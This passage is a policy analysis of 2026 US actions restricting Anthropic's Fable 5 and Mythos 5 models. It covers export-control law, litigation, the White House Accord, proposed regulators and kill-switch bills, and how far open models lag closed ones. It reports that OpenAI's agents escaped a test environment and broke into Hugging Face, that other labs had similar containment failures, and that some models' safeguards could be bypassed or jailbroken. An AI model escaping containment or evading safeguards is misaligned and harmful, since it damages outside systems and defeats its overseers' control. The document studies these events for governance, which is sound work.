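Finally, section 734.7 exempts software that has already spread widely. If using Fable 5 through a website doesn't transfer the software, there was nothing to license, and if it does, the exemption could apply, because Anthropic had been distributing the software publicly since 9 June, to what it described as hundreds of millions of people. The department could reply that a service which bars users in China isn't available to everyone. Its case would be much stronger for Mythos 5, which only selected partners had.

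### Three people who use the same model

A French engineer on a work visa handles Fable 5's weights at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Giving her the weights is probably a deemed export to France, because she is a foreign person and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control. She could argue that weights are more like object code, since machines run them and people don't read them, but neither Rozenshtein nor the Harvard Law Review essay takes that view. The department would still have to explain how a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China applies to her. The restriction would end if she became a permanent resident, even though her knowledge and access would be the same.

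A customer in London asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. He is outside the United States, so the ordinary export rule applies. His question goes to an American server and a summary comes back, but the weights never move. The bureau does not treat cloud services as exports, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains, and nothing in a contract summary is controlled technology. If he asked for help building a hacking tool that the regulations control, the reply itself might count as controlled technology. If Anthropic copied the weights to a server in London, that transfer would be an export no matter who used the server.

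If an Indian student in Boston asks for the same summary, nothing leaves the country, so the department has to rely on the deemed-export rule and show that Anthropic has released technology or source code to her. She has seen only an answer, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. Her American roommate could ask the same question and read the same reply without a licence.

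The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign staff who worked with the weights. Restricting them was the least useful part of the order for security, and some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The legal basis was much weaker for restricting the foreign users whom the government said it was worried about.

Anthropic could have read the letter narrowly, kept foreign employees away from the weights and gone on serving customers, but it would have risked criminal penalties on a disputed reading of the regulations. Reddie adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company by making the disruption the order caused obvious to everyone.

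### The Commerce Department's best argument

The department's strongest argument is that a model's replies may be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include "information necessary" for developing or using controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 tells a foreigner how to build such software, its reply may fall under that definition. Anthropic clearly releases each reply to the user, so this argument avoids the difficulty about access. Partly for this reason, Rozenshtein considered the order more legally plausible than the Pentagon's supply chain designation.

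But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, did not identify any dangerous type of reply, and did not name the controlled items the replies would help someone build. Most replies from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with weapons, so a ban on every reply makes sense only as a precaution, if the safeguards can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The legal argument therefore depends on the factual dispute about Amazon's bypass. The argument also concerns replies the model has not yet written, and the bureau has said that potential access is not a release.

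Distillation is another argument for export controls. A foreign lab that collects enough of a model's replies and trains its own model on them gradually acquires part of the technology. Anthropic has repeatedly complained about this, so it would be awkward for the company to deny the danger.

The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. This suggests that answering a question isn't a release just because the answers could be used for distillation. The comparison isn't perfect, because Anthropic's figures show foreign labs distilling on a very large scale. But those figures would support a rule against bulk collection, and they give little reason to restrict one student in Boston. The distillation argument would also apply to every capable hosted model, while the government restricted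 only two.

The Treasury's sanctions powers might have been a better fit in one respect, because its sanctions on Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act already cover some cloud-based services. But that statute exempts "informational materials", and Lutnick was acting under a different law. A related emergency order on information technology was written for imports from foreign adversaries, so it would have been an odd basis for stopping an American company from serving customers abroad.

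The department had a reasonable claim to control the weights and an arguable claim to control some replies, but neither claim easily extends to everything a foreigner might ask Fable 5.

### Legion's lawsuit and the bill in Congress

A customer was the first to challenge the order in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's claims that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its platform. Legion had developers working from Canada, so the order could have affected it even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed the government under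 threat of penalties.

Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers statute, and that no existing export classification covered cloud-hosted models. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

It also raised the claim, related to free speech, that Fable 5 and its replies are informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that the exemption for such materials, like the one for published software, protects free access to information, which is a First Amendment value. The claim is easier to make for the replies, which people read, than for the model itself, which is billions of numbers on a server. A court that accepted the claim would still have to decide how much protection the replies get, which the encryption cases of the 1990s left open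 even for source code.

The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on the order is known. The withdrawal restored Legion's access and left little for an injunction to achieve, so a judge might well decide that no dispute remains. Legion could reply that nothing prevents the government from sending another letter. Lutnick had said on 26 June that he could revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and an administration official had told Axios that any future model above the Mythos level would need to go through the government before release.

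Congress was already considering a bill that bears on the main legal question. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to an item as well as its export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, notes that the 2018 statute doesn't explicitly address remote access. The bill was still awaiting passage on 25 June, when FDD Action, an advocacy group, endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

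Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that existing law probably doesn't cover foreigners' use of American software over the internet. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. Supporters were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres, but the bill also covers software and technology. It could therefore give the department authority over the customer in London, which it lacked, or at least could not clearly show, in June. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department would first have to determine that use of the item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic of 12 June did not explain any such risk.

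## Voluntary accord, task force and proposed regulators, July to December 2026

The Commerce Department wrote its June order to keep foreigners from misusing two of Anthropic's models. On 21 July, three weeks after the department lifted the order, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, with no outsider instructing them, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out many steps without a person directing each one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test that prompted models to "pursue advanced exploitation", and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

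LawAI, a research institute on AI law, reported that by 24 August Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain their agents. The British case shows that a government tester can lose control of an agent too.

The powers the US government had used so far were poorly suited to this problem. A licence requirement for foreign users has no effect on software running inside the company. The review under the June executive order measures how well a model can hack when someone tells it to. It is also timed to release to partners, but OpenAI's model had reached someone else's servers while still unreleased. Officials now had to ask whether a lab could keep control of its model during training and testing.

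Anthropic and OpenAI were already asking for federal rules. In an open letter in June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block unsafe releases. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June and called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. A power to block releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, though, because the model did its damage before anyone proposed to release it.

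### The Accord of 29 September

What the labs got was voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, since Trump ordered the executive branch on the same day to adopt the new term. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised:

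1. Internal controls that watch a model, from training onwards, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among others, and that stop it from hacking or getting into systems it was not meant to reach.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work, and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

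The clause on internal controls responds directly to the events of the summer. It covers training as well as deployment, and biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber capability, so as written it is broader than the June executive order. The other three clauses specify who checks those controls. The checkers are all either company employees or outsiders the company hires, and their reports go to its board.

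The rest of the page is more general. The signatories affirmed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. They also accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time". Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The firm also notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, when the models were much weaker.

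Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing". Garance Burke notes in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) that the Trump administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The Cato Institute complains that nobody knows which agency will judge whether a company has kept its promises, or what would count as breaking them.

On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

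These dates make the Accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't. But the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and the board committees' compliance reviews are due the same day as the standards. The first reviews can therefore confirm that a company has an auditor and a board committee, but they will probably show little about whether it could contain an agent like OpenAI's.

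### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its charge is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in the technology. It also has 120 days, which run out at the beginning of February, to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies and to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It has no statutory power of its own, but Crowell & Moring list four leaders who already hold a good deal:

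- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum against it;
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce.

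Nobody on this list runs the Commerce Department, which handles export controls and houses the government's testing centre. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael showed the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this would overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's inclusion is slight evidence against that reading, since his agency works on consumer protection. The agency was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, according to reports cited by the Cato Institute.

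According to the Cato Institute, Michael also said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate" with the voluntary system, and that it had many other tools. If he meant this, the Accord is voluntary in the same sense as the pre-release review. A lab may decline, but it knows that in June the Commerce Department took a competitor's main product off the market with one letter.

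The threat is legally awkward for the government. Lutnick's June letter cited rules about foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, and a company's unwillingness to cooperate is not an obvious ground for requiring a licence under either. An official has also said in public that controls are a way to secure cooperation, which the next company could use as evidence of retaliation, the claim on which Anthropic won in California. But a lab about to launch a product may care more about the next three weeks than about winning in court the following year.

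### A testing centre without a director

To judge for themselves whether a lab's controls work, officials would need CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director took over in April, but the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also served as the centre's acting director.

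The centre has done more than these figures suggest. Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wrote in July that the centre had roughly 30 staff, had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with five major developers to test models before release. It has since stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress began asking why in August. By then, OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

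Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the first has become harder to dismiss since publication ended, because outsiders can't compare the testers' findings with the government's response.

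More money would not settle how to test agents. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing them, even in simple cases. Older tests of an agent booking a flight check whether it booked the right one, but miss a serious mistake it made on the way. The Hugging Face breach was that kind of failure, in which the intermediate steps mattered more than the result. The Accord also makes the centre's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what government testing is for if companies are to hire their own evaluators.

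### A review agency with emergency powers

Rasser proposes building a proper regulator around the centre. Two things were missing in June, a credible evaluator and a legal power to act on its findings, and he wants Congress to create both. Without the legal power, officials would still be using emergency tools poorly suited to the job. If they had that power but no evaluator, they would end up imposing restrictions based on claims nobody had checked.

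In ordinary cases, the agency would review a model for 30 days before release, have a third party validate the results, and write down its findings. For a credible and acute threat, it would have 72 hours to examine the claim. It could then impose a temporary order, but would have to get independent validation and publish a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, a missed deadline would end the order, and the courts could review the outcome.

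The available remedies would depend on how serious the problem was. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring. A model that gives moderate help to wrongdoers might stay on sale, but to fewer customers and with better logging. Temporary restrictions would apply when a model has dangerous capabilities and people can bypass its safeguards. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order and a classified review.

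Under this ladder, someone independent would have run the test, and the agency would then have had to explain in writing which rung it chose. That would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about which rung Amazon's finding belonged on.

Rasser expects sceptics to ask how anyone can review a frontier model in 72 hours when developers take months. He answers that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the ordinary review. That is reasonable for a jailbreak of a model on sale, but less so for an agent that escapes during training, because the model may not have been reviewed yet.

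The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* suggests a smaller change that uses existing agencies. The testing centre would review models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict one only after the centre issued a written finding. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would supply threat information, and Congress would set the standard of evidence for emergency action against a widely used product. This would at least have given weight to the testers' opinion in June, when they thought well of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic.

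The council also warns that, under any regulator, a company may stop sharing information with testers if that information can lead to a ban. It therefore recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what firms volunteer.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that how frontier AI is built and deployed can be constrained in ways that can be verified, reported on and independently audited. Such constraints suit the summer's failures better than tests of the finished model, because an auditor can check whether a lab isolated its test machines without first deciding how dangerous the model is. But a lab could follow every verifiable step and still release something harmful, so someone would need authority to act on the remaining risk.

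### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and adds duties as a developer's revenue and AI spending rise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

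Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, including loss of control. Large developers would also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Unlike the Accord's auditors, these auditors would produce a public report, with sensitive parts removed.

Very large developers would also have to retain an "independent verification organisation", a private body with a government licence and access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could apply this standard quite differently. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

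The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and a final order, which requires a written finding, lasting up to 90. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could get an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, an amount equal to the testing centre's current annual funding.

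The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, but nothing known about it suggests damage on the scale needed for an emergency order.

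The Act might not have prevented or shortened the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5, which lasted 18 days, because a provisional order can last 45 days on a preliminary determination alone. Lutnick could have acted just as fast if he thought the danger was imminent, but he would have had to identify a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage and say what Anthropic must do to end the order. Anthropic's main defence, that other models could write the same code, would also have been weaker than it looks, because the bill disregards information that people can already get elsewhere only if the source is not a foundation model.

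The bill requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to consider improvements in algorithms when revising the compute threshold, but it allows only increases, and better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. An Under Secretary who wanted to cover a dangerous model as efficient as DeepSeek's V3 would need Congress to lower it.

### Shutdown powers, bans and the state of play in Congress

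The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is simpler. Companies whose systems cost over $100 million in computing to train, and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, would have to keep the ability to shut them down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security. After consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security could order the company to slow the system down or switch it off. A company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

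Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, but it might not have covered the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill could also cover incidents that begin in tests, as soon as they affect a computer belonging to someone outside the test. Removing the testing exemption altogether would be a mistake, because labs have to provoke bad behaviour to study it.

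| | Who decides | On what standard | Appeal | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice since June | Commerce and other officials | None published for a restriction | An ordinary lawsuit | In use |
| Rasser's agency | A new review agency | A security finding that a third party has validated | Court review | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Expedited hearing, then federal court | In House committees |
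| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident covered by the bill | No special procedure reported | In House committee |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to make the main decision itself. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to switch it off. The ban's scope depends heavily on whether a model must meet all the criteria. If one were enough, the ban would cover products now on sale, because models could already break into simulated company networks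 in the spring.

None of this is law. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu hoped to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which unfinished bills have to start again. The midterm elections gave the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Those margins are comfortable for passing a bill but fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

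The main obstacle to the FRONTIER Act may be state law. California's safety disclosure law is already in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, according to Tam. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of the month, so the FRONTIER Act, the most prominent bipartisan bill, may lose its Republican author.

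It is unclear what legislation the president would sign. In February the White House told Utah's senate leader that a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and the bill died. That was before the summer's breaches, and Trump has since signed a one-page document that accepts legislation in principle.

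### Capture, politics and unwritten discretion

The usual objection to a regulator is that the companies it oversees will capture it. They have most of the experts and far more money than the testers, and an agency that relies on them for staff and information may come to adopt their views. They could also use it against smaller competitors. The opposite worry is that politicians will control the agency, which CAISSI's last eight months make easy to imagine.

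Rasser replies that the existing system is already captured. By his account, a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary shut down two models, with no independent check and no public record. The competitor, Amazon, is also an investor in Anthropic, so it wasn't simply acting against a rival, but his criticism still holds. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) similarly raises the question of whether a few personalities are making the decisions, since Amazon took its concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

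Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, restrict their moves to and from the industry, accredit several competing evaluators, and require unclassified findings. Congress would fund the agency through appropriations instead of fees from the labs, and would have to renew it periodically. These are sensible precautions against the industry but weaker ones against a determined president, because fixed terms only help if the courts let Congress limit his power to dismiss the agency's leaders. Funding is also uncertain. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year, more than eight times its current funding. Because orders would lapse under his proposal when deadlines pass, an understaffed agency would mostly fail by letting things through.

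The FRONTIER Act is more exposed to both political and industry influence. The Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would choose the Under Secretary and sign the emergency orders. Developers would hire their own verifiers, as companies choose their accountants, and so might prefer a lenient one. But the bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict, because a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

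The Cato Institute argues that the executive can pull a model from the market without publishing a reason, meeting a set threshold or allowing an appeal, and can threaten to do so whenever a company resists a "voluntary" agreement. It worries most about speech, because a president could punish a company for a chatbot he considers "too woke" and call it a safety decision.

Cato overstates the lack of recourse. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures and won a preliminary injunction within 17 days, partly because the law required written findings that a judge could read. But Cato is right about June, when the letter gave no reasons and the government withdrew the order before any known court ruling. The secrecy also makes abuse hard to prove or disprove, including any claim that Lutnick restricted Fable 5 out of hostility to Anthropic.

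Under the FRONTIER Act, a biased Secretary could still issue an order for political reasons, but he would have to claim a danger of mass injury or enormous damage and defend that claim at a hearing. It would be hard to argue that a chatbot's opinions pose such a danger. These requirements would be a real improvement on letting the same Secretary act by sending a letter without reasons.

A remaining drawback is that every developer would have to wait. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared pre-release review to drug approval, and Lawfare notes that even supporters of regulation fear such licensing could stifle innovation while China competes. Rasser answers that a 30-day review would mostly run alongside tests labs do anyway, and that companies can plan for a scheduled delay but not for a sudden shutdown. The second argument assumes that sudden shutdowns would stop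 once the agency existed.

The FRONTIER Act might not stop federal officials from restricting models under older powers. Its emergency order would be their only way to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", but export controls and supply chain designations rest on other grounds. An official who wanted to avoid the Act's hearing could describe the same fear as a matter of foreign access or military supply. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the older powers in the same law that creates the new one.

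## What one country's controls can achieve: China, allies and open models

The US government can order Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, but it can't recall weights that a Chinese lab has published online. The effect of an American restriction therefore depends on how soon someone outside US control offers an equivalent model.

This problem arose within ten days of the June order. Developers were trying out GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the weekend of 20 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were switched off. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) credited it with matching the agentic abilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8. A security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. The Commerce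 Department's testers at CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, based on its general index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it randomly redrew its benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's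 best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

The measured lag also depends on the starting point. Epoch scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind if the lag is counted from GPT-5's release, but five months behind if it is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's, when the top score rose above Kimi K2.6's. The second count is closer to Epoch's method.

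Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures an open model's lag from the release date of the closed model it matches. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short cyber tasks, allowing five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before. In longer attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such tests. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

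GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their big jump in April. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would repeat that jump. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American testing centres reported their joint evaluation in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it finished the 32-step attack that no model had finished before April. That was about 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But on average Kimi K3 reached only step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6 in February, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It therefore lagged by a little over three months on first success and by more than five months on average performance.

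Two other estimates of the cyber lag fall within AISI's range of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open model in October. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that an earlier study by Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months. That study used 291 tasks and covered closed models up to February 2026.

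| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open model, general abilities | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models, cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |

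The true gap could be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. Leading closed labs also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts that may degrade them.

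Closed models, meanwhile, keep improving. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had not planted a route in for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If an open-weight model matches this result four to seven months after the test, it will do so between April and July 2027.

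### What distillation contributes

The Chinese labs' lag is far more certain than how much of their speed comes from distillation. Anthropic's complaint that three labs collected 16 million exchanges with Claude is evidence of copying, but it doesn't show how much the copying improved their models. If each exchange held 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. However, the *s1* experiment improved a model's reasoning with only 1,000 copied examples, so a small amount of well-chosen data can still matter a lot.

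Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led open models on cyber tasks in June, though Z.ai was not one of the three labs that Anthropic accused of distillation. Z.ai may have distilled another company's model without being caught, but its lead is a reason to doubt that stopping the three known campaigns would have made open models much less capable at cyber tasks.

Kimi K3's uneven results fit the distillation theory a little better. It did much worse than the leading American models on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get towards exploiting 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. If a hosted model refuses to write exploits, a lab copying it gets few exploits to train on, so distillation might transfer general coding ability without much skill at writing exploits. But a lab with fewer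 chips, or less interest in hacking, might produce a model with the same weakness.

If distillation does shorten the lag, withholding a model slows copying, because nobody can collect answers from a model they can't use. Closing fraudulent accounts would also slow copying, though less, and everyone else could keep using the model.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose the government restricts a model for *R* days, and others need *L* days to match it by other means. An adversary who would otherwise have used the model at once then has to wait for whichever period is shorter:

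delay = min(*R*, *L*)

With a four-month lag, the 18-day shutdown in June could delay an adversary by 18 days at most. A year-long restriction would delay an adversary by four months, then burden American customers for another eight without adding to the delay. Once a restriction has lasted as long as the lag, only measures that lengthen the lag can help, such as better security for weights, limits on chips, or action against bulk distillation.

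The delay is useful if defenders repair their software in the meantime. They have to find the flaws, write fixes, and get users to install them, and early access to a strong model can greatly shorten the first two steps. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, with access to Mythos Preview, after fixing about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes part of the increase to its engineers' improved techniques for running the models and filtering out false reports. A head start also gives defenders time to learn how to use the tool.

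Models can't make users install updates. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some people are slow to update. Suppose a vendor takes 30 days to find and fix its flaws. Suppose also that, among users with automatic updates, half of those still unprotected install the fix every 30 days, while in hospitals and factories, where someone has to test each update first, it takes 90 days for half of the remaining unprotected users to install it.

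| Delay | Time left to install | Protected, automatic updates | Protected, slow updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | None | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 90 days | 88% | 50% |
| 7 months | 180 days | 98% | 75% |

These update speeds are invented, but the calculation shows why the difference between four and seven months matters much more to a hospital than to a browser user. An 18-day delay ends before the vendor in the example has shipped anything.

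The table assumes that defenders have the model while attackers don't, but for much of the June shutdown defenders lost the same tools that the order was meant to keep from attackers. Fable 5 was off for everyone, and the selected American partners waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back.

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, given 18 recent Firefox security patches, built working exploits for eight of them by itself. The company's public models could also build some with their safeguards off. By late October attackers could do this with an open model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers into one-click exploits for about $1,000 each. Restricting the best American model still protects users from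 flaws that only the best model can find, but it no longer protects those who are slow to install a published fix.

A short delay can still be useful. If a safeguard is faulty, the developer may need only a couple of weeks to repair it, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. A vendor that already has a patch for a serious flaw may need only a few days to get it to most users. Defenders who always get the strongest model first can also stay ahead, because each new model renews their head start of a few months. These benefits favour a staged release like Project Glasswing over a shutdown.

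Price differences somewhat weaken the case for delay. At advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

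### What China controls

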